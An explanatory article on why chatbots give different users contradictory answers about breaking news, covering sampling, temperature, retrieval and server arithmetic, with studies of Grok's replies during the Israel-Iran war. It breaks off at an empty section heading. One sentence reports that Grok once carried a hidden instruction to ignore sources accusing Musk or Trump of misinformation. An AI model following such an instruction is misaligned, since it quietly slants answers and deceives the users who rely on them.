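# When a chatbot gives different people different answers about the same news event

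## What happens when thousands of people ask one chatbot about the same event?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok generate their answers partly at random, so two people who ask the same chatbot the same question can get different replies. Often only the wording differs. During a breaking event, when the published facts are incomplete and still changing, the replies can also disagree about what happened.

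Typically, a video of a bombed building collects millions of views on a social network in a day, before anyone has traced it, and several thousand people ask a chatbot whether it is real. The chatbot answers yes to some, with plausible detail about the location, and no to others, with an equally plausible explanation of the visual signs of AI generation. In a similar case in June 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gave opposite answers about a fake video of a destroyed airport, sometimes minutes apart, as MPR News reported in *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025).

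### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

Each chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers have trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The model takes in everything so far (the company's instructions, the user's question and the answer up to this point) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens are words or pieces of words. A formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. The software adds the new token to the text, and the computation starts again.

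An answer might begin "The footage appears to be", with "genuine" and "fabricated" as the only likely next tokens. The rest of the answer tends to follow from whichever one is drawn, because every later token depends on the words before it. After "genuine", the chatbot will usually give reasons why the footage is genuine. One draw can therefore decide the verdict, and the confident explanation that follows is poor evidence that the chosen word was much more likely than the other. Many current chatbots produce reasoning before the visible answer, and in those the verdict may be decided in the same way during the reasoning.

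How often the less likely token comes up depends partly on a setting called temperature, *T*. If token *i* has logit *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

so each probability is proportional to exp(logit/*T*), and the sum underneath only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Say "genuine" has a logit of 2, "fabricated" has a logit of 1, and no other token matters. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are 73% and 27%. Halving the temperature to 0.5 sharpens them to 88% and 12%, and doubling it to 2 flattens them to 62% and 38%. As *T* approaches 0 the top token takes everything, which amounts to greedy decoding: always choosing the most probable next token. Temperature never changes which token is ahead. Someone typing into an ordinary chat app usually has no way to set it.

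The model's training text ends at some date, so the chatbot needs retrieval for later events. It sends a query to a search engine, opens some of the results and adds text from them to the model's input before the answer begins. The probabilities of each next word then depend on those pages as well as on the question, so two runs that fetch different pages can give different answers.

Chatbots' accuracy on recent news depends mostly on retrieval, the step in which they search the web for articles. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026, drawing on each day's BBC reporting in six languages. The four best systems scored above 90%. When the researchers switched web search off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%, on questions with five options where blind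 guessing would give 20%. Retrieval failures accounted for over 70% of all errors, and a model that had found the right article almost always extracted the right answer from it. The test conditions were favourable, because the BBC is easy for search engines to find and the questions came with answer options. In a one-day check without those options, scores dropped by 16–17% on average. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but they depend just as much on retrieval for fresh events.

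### Wording, emphasis and contradiction

Most differences between two answers are harmless, so a count of every difference will look needlessly alarming. Suppose there has been an explosion at a port. If one reply reads "four people died" and another reads "the death toll stands at four", they differ only in wording. If a third reply is mostly about the rescue effort and a fourth is mostly about the port's safety record, they differ in emphasis or coverage. Their readers will learn different things and may form different views of who is to blame, but both replies can be true. If a fifth reply puts the death toll at eleven, it contradicts the first, because the two cannot both be true.

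Deciding whether two answers contradict each other takes some care. A toll of "at least four" is compatible with a toll of eleven. "Four" at nine in the morning and "eleven" at noon may both be accurate reports of the official toll at the time, in which case the second is an update. Hedged verdicts are harder to classify. "Probably real" and "probably fake" each leave room for the other outcome, but they cannot both be right about which is more likely, and someone deciding whether to share a video will treat them as opposites. A reply that declines to give a verdict contradicts neither a yes nor a no, but it leaves its reader in quite a different position from someone who got a yes.

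### From one model's odds to a number of people

An answer's share is the fraction of replies that make the same claim, in any wording, when a chatbot is asked the same question many times. If 30 out of 100 replies are some version of "the video is real", that answer's estimated share is 30%.

If the share of "real" answers is 30%, each user has a 30% chance of getting that answer, and about 3,000 of 10,000 users will get it. The standard deviation is the square root of 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 46 people, so the count will be between 2,900 and 3,100 about 97% of the time. The total is therefore nearly fixed in advance, even though nobody can predict which answer a given person will get. If everyone else gets "fake", two users picked at random have a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) of getting contradictory answers.

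Even a rare false answer can reach many people when enough of them ask. If a chatbot gives it 1% of the time and 200,000 people ask, about 2,000 will get it. A tester who asked the question 20 times would miss it about 82% of the time.

An accuracy score does not show what share of users get each answer to a question. Suzgun and colleagues scored one answer from each chatbot to each question. On such a test, a chatbot could score 90% by giving every user the same answers, nine in ten of them right. It could also score 90% by getting every question right nine times in ten, so that about a tenth of the people asking about any event get a wrong answer. Researchers would have to ask each question repeatedly to tell these cases apart.

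A high answer share does not make an answer true. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly identified an altered photograph from a White House state dinner as authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Copilot cited insufficient evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). Grok users who compared their answers would have been misled by the agreement between them.

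### What is different about a breaking event

A model's training text contains the capital of France thousands of times, so when someone asks for it, one token is far more probable than the rest and random sampling hardly matters. A breaking event happened after training ended, so the answer depends on the pages the chatbot retrieves. In the first hours, those pages have little detail, disagree with one another, or repeat a claim that later turns out to be false. When the evidence is split, the probabilities can easily be split too, and random sampling then produces contradictory answers.

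People often ask Grok about claims that are still emerging. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 exchanges between X users and Grok from March to May 2025. About 80% of the requests were replies within existing threads, where users were reacting to claims as they emerged. Human corrections tend to arrive later, if at all. X's Community Notes system displays corrections written by volunteers if enough other volunteers rate them as helpful. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Only 968 ever displayed a note, and only 55 displayed one before the first question to Grok, so Grok almost never had a displayed note to draw on when it was first asked about a post.

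Published fact-checks may not stop chatbots from repeating misinformation. The British charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims before and after publishing its own articles on them, and multiple models gave misinformation both times. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists the Bondi Beach attack, the killing of Alex Pretti and US strikes on Iran among the events about which Grok confidently spread false information. Mantzarlis thinks Grok's verdicts may be right more often than wrong overall and may improve over time, but advises against relying on a single verdict while the news is changing quickly.

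The share of replies that give each version of a breaking event can change over time, so the number of people who get each version depends on when they ask. For example, 8,000 people might ask in the first six hours, when 40% of replies are false, and 2,000 might ask the next day, when better reporting has cut that to 5%. In total, 3,300 of the 10,000 people, or 33%, would get a false answer, but a researcher who tested the chatbot on the second day would report 5%.

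### How many people get news this way

A growing minority of people get news from chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, puts weekly use at 10% across the countries it surveys, up from 7% a year earlier. Use is 17% among the youngest adults and 5% among the oldest. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news. According to a Pew Research Center survey described in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes as of August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never did. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises a separate survey of nine countries. Across the six countries with earlier figures, 9% of people used AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024.

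Press Gazette's country-by-country analysis of the Digital News Report found no rise in the US or the UK, but Pew's US figure rose by more than half. The Digital News Report asked about weekly use, while Pew asked about use "at least sometimes" and ran its survey in late August, after the Digital News Report had come out. The increase worldwide is fairly clear, but its size in the US is less certain.

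Even fewer people turn to chatbots first for breaking news. When Pew asked 3,560 American adults in December 2025 where they go first to learn more about a breaking story, 1% named chatbots, as PRSA's *Breaking News Paths* (2026) and Mediaite's *Overhyped?* both reported. News organisations had 36%, search engines 28% and social media 19%. Still, 1% of American adults is roughly 2.7 million people, and the 19% who start with social media include people who will come across Grok there.

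Search is harder to assess. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports another Pew survey, in which 77% of American adults said they see these summaries at least sometimes. That is far more than use chatbots for news. But according to the Reuters Institute, Google turns off AI Overviews for some news queries, particularly those on breaking or developing stories, and shows original reporting instead. So the 77% figure doesn't measure how many people get AI answers about breaking events.

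### One answer in private, many in public

In a private chat, each person sees only one of the answers the chatbot might give. The screen doesn't show whether the chatbot would give that answer 55% of the time or 99%, or that someone else has just received the opposite one. The user could ask again or open the sources. In the Reuters Institute's survey, about 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often click through from AI to the original news story. That leaves more than half of the chatbot news users with little beyond the reply itself. Simon reports that 72% of people who used AI for news trusted the answers.

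Anyone on X can tag Grok under a post, and its public reply appears in the thread, where Grok may already have given another user a different answer. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests on X to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform, according to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception.

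A reader who scrolls far enough on X may therefore notice that the same chatbot has given contradictory answers, but probably few do. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies rarely reach anyone beyond the person who asked, so asking it a question on X is closer to a private chat than the public setting suggests.

Because Grok replies in public, outsiders can collect its answers by the hundred thousand, but MPR News noted that chatbot makers have not shared data on how often people ask about current events. Much of what is known about contradictory answers during live events therefore comes from one chatbot on one platform. People also phrase their requests to Grok differently, tag it at different points in a thread and ask at different hours, so when two of its answers conflict, randomness in how it generates text is only one possible cause.

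## Why does the same question get different answers?

Two people who type the same question into the same chatbot may still give the language model different input, because the model also receives the company's instructions, the user's earlier messages and the text of retrieved web pages, any of which can differ. Even if the whole input is identical, the answers can differ because of random sampling or small differences in the servers' arithmetic. An "identical prompt" therefore rules out more causes if it means everything the model receives than if it means only the typed question.

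| Can this cause a difference? | Same typed question | Same full input | Same full input at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product changes and routing | Yes | Only if the model or server differs | Only if the model or server differs |
| User context | Yes | No | No |
| Retrieval | Yes | No | No |
| Sampling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Product changes and routing

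Companies keep changing their chatbots, so people who ask at different times may be using different software. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok had a standing instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI, the company behind Grok, blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In July 2025, an update changed how Grok interpreted posts on X and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. That is long enough to cover most of the early questions about a breaking event.

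A fault can also affect some users but not others at the same time. In August and early September 2025, three bugs intermittently lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude, which runs on three hardware platforms. InfoQ (2025) reported that the problem looked like normal variation at first.

Some services also route requests among several models, though this may matter less than it sounds. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, 50 times each from Germany and 50 times each from the United States. Two answers to the same question from the same chatbot and country put a different item first 32% of the time. Some sets of answers carried a mixture of model labels, but this had no consistent effect on how well the answers agreed. The time between two answers didn't affect their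 agreement either, which suggests that product changes didn't cause the differences.

### User context

The answer to a follow-up question depends on the conversation before it, and some chatbots also carry information from one conversation to another. ChatGPT stores some facts about users at their request and others automatically, as *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes. In simulated conversations, *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) found that memories that clarified a request made answers more accurate, while irrelevant ones led to off-topic answers. It's unclear how much this matters for a question such as whether a video is real. Stored memories can't explain the 32% figure, because Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected all their answers without logging in.

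Location had a small effect on average in the same experiment. The researchers scored the similarity of two ordered lists from 0 to 1, with more weight on the top items. Comparing a German answer with an American one, instead of two answers from the same country, lowered the score by 0.03 for ChatGPT, 0.04 for Gemini and less than 0.01 for Perplexity. But for about one question in six, the score dropped by more than 0.10 on at least one chatbot. Location would presumably matter more for a question about local emergency services than for one about a foreign war. The user's device can matter too. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews drew on an average of 10.4 sources for mobile searches and 9.4 for desktop searches, and that the sources differed more between devices than between locations.

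On X, the most important context is usually the thread. The meaning of "@grok is this true?" depends on the post above it, so people who type the same words can be asking different questions. Even under the same video, two people may tag Grok beneath different replies, such as one that calls the video fake and another that names the street where it was supposedly filmed.

### Retrieval

A chatbot decides whether to search, how many searches to run and what words to use, and a difference in any of these choices can change which pages it reads.

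*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026) examines a working system at Adobe that answers questions about product documentation. The researchers ran each of 739 questions ten times with the same settings. The system found the page with the answer in at least one of the ten runs for 69% of the questions, but in all ten for only 51%. About a quarter of all pairs of answers to the same question (8,092 of 33,255) differed in what they told the user. In 44% of the differing pairs, the two runs first diverged at retrieval, and the most common single reason was that one run had begun with more searches than the other. In 18%, the two runs had followed the same path and only the final text differed.

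Those percentages probably overstate the role of retrieval somewhat. If two runs made different searches and then sampled different words, the method counts the pair under retrieval, even if the searches didn't affect the answer.

In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) found an even larger role for retrieval in Reddit Answers, which summarises Reddit posts and comments. They submitted 10,000 questions three times each, about five hours apart. For questions from large Reddit communities, two runs retrieved exactly the same posts 42% of the time, and in 90% of those cases the answers were nearly identical. When the posts differed, only one of 8,657 pairs of answers was nearly identical. For smaller communities, the posts matched only 25% of the time.

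ChatGPT's answers, by contrast, can differ even when their visible sources match. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues looked at pairs of ChatGPT answers that had used the same search query and cited the same websites. Their average similarity was 0.82, compared with 0.73 for ChatGPT as a whole, so matching the visible sources brought the lists only about a third of the way to being identical. This may be partly because a chatbot can read pages it doesn't cite, or different pages on the same website. But ChatGPT also seems to add a good deal of variation of its own, whereas Reddit Answers writes almost the same text whenever it has the same posts, so nearly all of its variation comes from retrieval.

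None of these three studies used breaking news. Product manuals hardly change from hour to hour, and Busch-Geertsema and colleagues chose questions whose answers were stable. During a breaking event, search results change as newsrooms publish, so retrieval could well matter more.

### What retrieval errors look like on fresh news

The best evidence on retrieval for fresh news comes from the 2,100-question BBC test by Suzgun and colleagues. The test measured accuracy, so it shows what happens when retrieval goes wrong but not how often retrieval differs between repeated runs.

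Each day, the researchers had a language model write 25 questions for each of six BBC services, based on that day's articles. The questions asked for details such as a figure, a place or the exact words of a quotation, and the four wrong options were plausible and close to the right answer. All six chatbots answered at about the same time with web search on. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, and Grok 4 was less than a point behind. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. In the one-day check without answer options, accuracy fell most for GPT-4o mini, by about 22 points, and least for Gemini 3 Pro, by about 11. Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers included a false detail in a question.

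They then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39%, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 33%, it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right page. One question in Hindi, for example, asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC article gave 7%, but the chatbot relied on English-language pages that gave 10–12%. Its answer matched what it had read and counted as wrong only because it differed from the article behind the question.

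A chatbot could easily give two users contradictory answers without making anything up, because it may open different pages each time. If one page puts the death toll at four and another puts it at eleven, the chatbot can report each page accurately and still give the users incompatible figures.

### Data voids

The risk is greatest when there is little reliable material to find. Researchers who study search engines call a topic a data void when people search for it but few credible sources cover it. Unreliable pages then rise to the top of the results, which is also a problem for chatbots that rely on a search engine.

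In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots handle false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin. On one day in April 2025, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots from two cities, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 cited Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered, rather than prompts about broad claims that many outlets had already debunked.

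The researchers concluded that gaps in coverage explained these citations better than a successful campaign to plant falsehoods in chatbots. The sample was small, and they could not fully rule out that the models had made up some of the false answers. Still, the pattern fits a system that answers from whatever it can find.

A breaking event often begins as a data void, because people start asking before reporters have established anything. If the only page about an explosion carries a false claim, every user may get the same false answer. Contradictions become more likely when a few pages disagree, since the answer depends on which ones the chatbot opens. So the first good report could increase contradictions for a while, even as it reduces the share of false answers.

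### Sampling

Sampling affects retrieval as well as the final text, because the model writes its own search queries. When one of Adobe's runs made three searches and another made four, Gupta and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to random draws in the model's planning. A single unlikely word in a search query can bring up different pages and change everything after it.

Once the chatbot has retrieved its pages, sampling makes it very unlikely that two long answers will match word for word. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens and the most probable token has a 99% chance at each step. The chance of drawing the most probable token every time is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. Almost all departures from the most probable token will be harmless, such as "said" in place of "stated". The dangerous ones occur at the few points where the next word determines what the answer claims and the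 model's probabilities are split between different words.

In 185 of the 1,454 pairs of Adobe answers that followed the same path and differed only in the final text, the two answers directly contradicted each other on a fact. That is about one in eight of those pairs, but under 1% of all the pairs in the study.

Setting the temperature to 0 would remove the random draws, but developers can't do this with every model. OpenAI's reasoning models don't support the setting, and DeepSeek says in its documentation that its reasoning model accepts a temperature but ignores it, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026).

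### Why temperature 0 still varies

At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same answer, but on commercial servers it often doesn't. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model computes its logits from an enormous number of such sums, often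 in formats that keep only two or three decimal digits.

The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is processing at once. Servers group requests from different users into batches because this uses the chips more efficiently. When the batch is large, each of a chip's many cores can compute a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and add up their partial results at the end. This adds the same numbers in a different order, which may change the last digit of the result.

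The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service, so someone who asks a question at a busy moment can get slightly different logits from someone who asks it at a quiet one. No text passes between users. Anthropic has said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand. Batch effects are compatible with that statement, since neither order of addition is better than the other.

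Usually the change is far too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks higher. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the answer can differ even more.

Most servers lack batch invariance, so the result for one request can change depending on the other requests in its batch. Another common explanation is that the chips finish thousands of parallel calculations in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this isn't the cause here, because a server that processes exactly the same batch again gets exactly the same result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed doesn't help either, because the seed only controls the random draws.

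Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip) with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers were the same.

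That first split was only a difference in wording, since Queens is part of New York City. The figure of 80 counts every distinct text, however small the difference, so it doesn't show that any two contradicted each other. Feynman's life is also a settled subject, and the model has plenty of training text about it. Batch-invariant kernels are slower, which *LLM-42* (2026) suggests may be why deterministic serving is mostly limited to debugging and verification.

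### When rounding changes the answer

Even at temperature 0, a model's answers to harder questions can change between runs. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. Accuracy on the same set differed by up to 15% between runs. The chosen option was much more stable than the wording. On one set about following directions, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but produced identical text for only 46%. On college mathematics, it chose the same option in all ten runs for only half of the questions.

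The researchers could not inspect the companies' servers, so they could only guess at the cause. But when they ran one of the smaller models on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, the variation disappeared, which fits the batching explanation. All five models are now old, so the 15% figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect in current ones.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models, two of them reasoning models, at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. That set has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. The variation almost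 vanished when the models used a number format that keeps more digits. Reasoning models are more prone to this variation because they write thousands of tokens before they answer, and a near-tie between possible next tokens at any point can change the reasoning that follows.

A small shift in probabilities can change which word a model chooses. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, while on another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature 0, that reversal changed the word every time. With ordinary sampling it would have mattered much less, because the model would have chosen each word almost half the time on either set-up, and "know" would have become only about 3 percentage points less likely.

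For ordinary chatbot users, arithmetic is probably a minor cause of different answers compared with sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that its effects on token probabilities are negligible when those probabilities are close to 0 or 1, but significant when they are between 0.2 and 0.8. A model's probabilities would fall in that middle range if the evidence about a breaking event were split, but even then the random draw accounts for most of the disagreement.

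### How an experiment could separate the causes

Goyal and colleagues compared runs that happened to retrieve the same posts with runs that didn't. Their comparison is suggestive, but questions that always bring up the same posts may also be easier to answer consistently. A cleaner test would give every run the same posts.

During a breaking event, researchers could ask a chatbot "is this video real?" 50 times within a few minutes, from fresh accounts in one location, and save the full text of the pages that each run retrieved. They could then turn search off, give the model one saved set of pages, and ask the question 100 times. Any contradictions between those answers must come from sampling or arithmetic. Repeating this at temperature 0, if the model allows it, would leave arithmetic as the only possible cause. They could then do the same with each of the other saved sets and see how much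 the share of "real" answers varied between sets.

Say every answer is either "real" or "fake", and let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the share of "real" answers when the model reads page set *k*. If *p̄* is the average of these shares, weighted by how often the chatbot retrieves each set, then the chance that two random users get opposite answers splits into two parts:

$$2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \text{average of } 2p_k(1-p_k) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_k)$$

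The disagreement between two users' answers has two parts. The first remains when both answers come from the same pages. Retrieval adds the second, which grows as the two sets of pages lead the model toward more different answers.

A chatbot might retrieve one of two page sets with equal probability for each user. If the model says "real" 90% of the time after reading one set and 10% after reading the other, two users will disagree 50% of the time. Giving them the same pages would cut disagreement to 18%, so retrieval accounts for 32 of the 50 percentage points, and sampling and arithmetic account for the other 18. If the model instead says "real" 50% of the time after reading either set, users will still disagree 50% of the time, but giving them the same pages won't reduce their disagreement.

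Outside researchers could only approximate this experiment. They can paste saved pages into a model through a developer interface, but they may not know the consumer app's full instructions or exactly which passages it passes to the model. They would also have to keep the pages in the same order, since changing the order can change the model's answer. The company that runs the chatbot could do the experiment much more precisely, because it can record and replay the model's whole input.

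## How often do repeated answers contradict one another?

Published figures for how often a chatbot's repeated answers conflict range from under 1% of pairs to about half, mostly because researchers asked very different questions of different generations of chatbots. The best figures from a live event come from Grok's public replies to questions that people worded themselves. The researchers who repeated identical questions at the same time chose subjects on which the facts had mostly settled.

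### A fake airport video and 312 replies

The fullest record from a live event is DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, from June 2025. DFRLab researches online disinformation at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. It collected Grok's posts on X in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June, the first days of the war, and used a language model to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half dealt with misinformation and verification, such as whether a video was real.

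One AI-generated video with more than 6.8 million views showed a destroyed airport, supposedly Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv. The person who posted it claimed it was real and challenged other users to check with Grok. When the poster tagged Grok, it replied that the video was "likely fabricated", but other users tagged it another 353 times and got 312 replies.

Some of Grok's replies denied that the airport had been destroyed, while others confirmed damage from strikes, sometimes within the same minute. Some attributed the damage to a Houthi missile attack on Ben Gurion on 4 May. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. A few of these errors arose because Grok reported seeing the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

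Before X displayed a community note under the post, 31% of Grok's replies accepted that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, or 34% counting replies that accepted the damage but named another airport. If all the other replies rejected the footage, two people picked at random had about a 45% chance (2 × 0.34 × 0.66) of getting opposite answers on whether the damage was real. The chance was lower if some of those other replies gave no clear verdict.

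Grok's accuracy improved almost as soon as the community note appeared, although some replies still called the footage real. The earliest screenshot of the note dates from 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it at 2:40. It went on to cite the note 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but the timing and the citations make the note the likely cause of the improvement. Most posts that people ask Grok about, however, never display a note.

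DFRLab describes the users' prompts as similar, not identical. The news can't have changed much between contradictory answers given within the same minute, but differences in wording and thread could still explain some of the contradictions. So although the 31% is a good measure of what the people who asked were told, it is a poor measure of how much the chatbot's answers vary when the same question is repeated.

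Grok also contradicted itself about who ran certain accounts. It called one account, Daily Iran Military, "the official account of Iran's military" in one reply and "not the official Iranian military account" in another. With a second AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok instead repeated the same error. In several replies, it judged the video real based on reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports were accurate about the strikes but couldn't show whether this video was genuine.

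### A claim that got the same answer every time

Some viral claims in those days drew consistent answers. On 13 June, someone posted on X that Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general, was secretly working for Israel and was alive and safe there. The same account had posted the claim before as an April Fools' joke, but this time it got over four million views, and many people asked Grok about it. DFRLab examined more than 170 of the replies and found that Grok consistently said it couldn't verify the claim.

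That is quite strong evidence of consistency. If Grok had answered differently 2% of the time, DFRLab would have had only about a 3% chance of finding no exceptions among 170 independent replies.

The available evidence may explain why the two cases differed. In the airport case, Grok had to judge a picture, and true reports of Iranian strikes made damage at an Israeli airport plausible. For the Qaani claim, Grok presumably had little to read beyond the rumour itself, so "cannot verify" was the obvious answer. Two cases can't prove this explanation, but they show that a breaking event doesn't always produce contradictory answers, even on the same chatbot in the same week.

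### Identical questions in 2023

Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024) used a cleaner design in *Stochastic lies*. In October 2023 they wrote 28 questions about common Russian disinformation claims on the war in Ukraine, such as whether Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas. Four people each typed every question into three chatbots (Perplexity; Google's Bard, now Gemini; and Microsoft's Bing Chat, now Copilot) at around the same time and from the same university network, starting a new chat for each question. This gave 336 answers, four to each question from each chatbot.

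The researchers marked each answer as matching the experts' answer fully, partly or not at all, with a separate mark for no response. They then compared each chatbot's four runs in pairs using Hamming loss, which here is the fraction of questions on which two runs got different marks.

Difference scores between two runs of the same chatbot ranged from 0.03 for Perplexity (one of 28 questions) to 0.53 for Bing Chat (fifteen questions). The highest score between two different chatbots was 0.60, so asking Bing Chat twice could change the result almost as much as switching to a competitor.

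The researchers describe the 53% as users getting fundamentally different interpretations more than half the time, which somewhat overstates the result. A change from a full match to a partial match counts as a difference, even though both answers may be compatible. The figure is also the largest of 18 comparisons (six pairs of runs for each of three chatbots), so a typical pair differed less. The marking also involved some judgment. Two people who marked the same sample agreed well but not perfectly (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement) before they settled their differences by discussion.

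Some of the differences were real contradictions. One run of Bard denied that Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas, while another called it a realistic possibility. Estimates of the number of Russian soldiers killed ranged from 34,000 to 300,000 across all the answers, although much of that spread may be between different chatbots rather than between runs of the same one. But all three chatbots consistently rejected the claims that Nazis ruled Ukraine and that Ukraine had made up the Bucha massacre.

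Answers also varied in whether they warned the reader about a false Russian claim. Two runs of Bard differed on this for up to half of the questions. An answer without a warning can still be true, so this is usually a difference in coverage. But it may matter a good deal to someone who has just seen the claim online.

The chatbots in this study ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM, which are several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. The researchers also avoided questions about developing issues. But they did establish that people who typed the same words at about the same time could get contradictory answers on a well-documented subject. They thought random sampling was the most likely reason, but all three chatbots were also searching the web, so retrieving different pages may have contributed.

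### Current chatbots on policy questions

The rate of outright reversal can be very low for current consumer chatbots. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same two sets of questions to five chatbot set-ups twice a day for 30 days, from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The set-ups were Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, Mistral's Vibe, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort.

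One set covered 40 presidential actions, from the Obama administration to the second Trump administration, each to be scored from −5 to +5 for its long-term effect on the United States. The other covered 15 hypothetical reforms, each to be scored from 1 to 5. Each run used a new temporary chat, and the second run of the day immediately followed the first, with an identical prompt. Vasilyev collected 16,500 judgments in all.

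Two answers from the same day conflict most clearly when one score is positive and the other negative. Each set-up produced 1,200 same-day pairs (40 actions on 30 days), and the signs differed in under 1% of pairs for each Claude set-up, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini. Two different set-ups gave opposite signs 4.3% of the time on average, only slightly more often than Gemini did when asked twice.

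The answers disagreed much more than average on a few actions, so an average over many questions is a poor guide to how much they disagree on a particular one. Across all chatbots and days, 54% of scores for the expansion of parole and asylum admissions were positive, 29% were negative and 17% were zero. Two of those scores drawn at random would have opposite signs about 31% of the time (2 × 0.54 × 0.29). Some of that disagreement is between different chatbots rather than between runs of the same one, but the rate is still far above the average. Scores for the reshaping of the federal judiciary covered the whole scale, from −5 to +5.

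The same-day figures probably understate how much answers would differ between ordinary users, whose prompts vary in small ways. Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions each day but used the same order for both of that day's runs. Scores from the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, and scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the new order, because one more day of news could hardly have changed the verdict on actions that were months or years old. The scores then drifted slowly, by a further 0.06 to 0.14 points over the next 24 days, for every set-up except Mistral.

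These are policy judgments with no known answer to check them against. A change from +1 to −1 means much less than a change from +5 to −5, but both count as reversals. The most recent action was more than half a year old, and most were within the models' training data. Breaking news is not, so its reversal rate is more likely to be above the 1–4% found here than below it.

### Changes that users couldn't see

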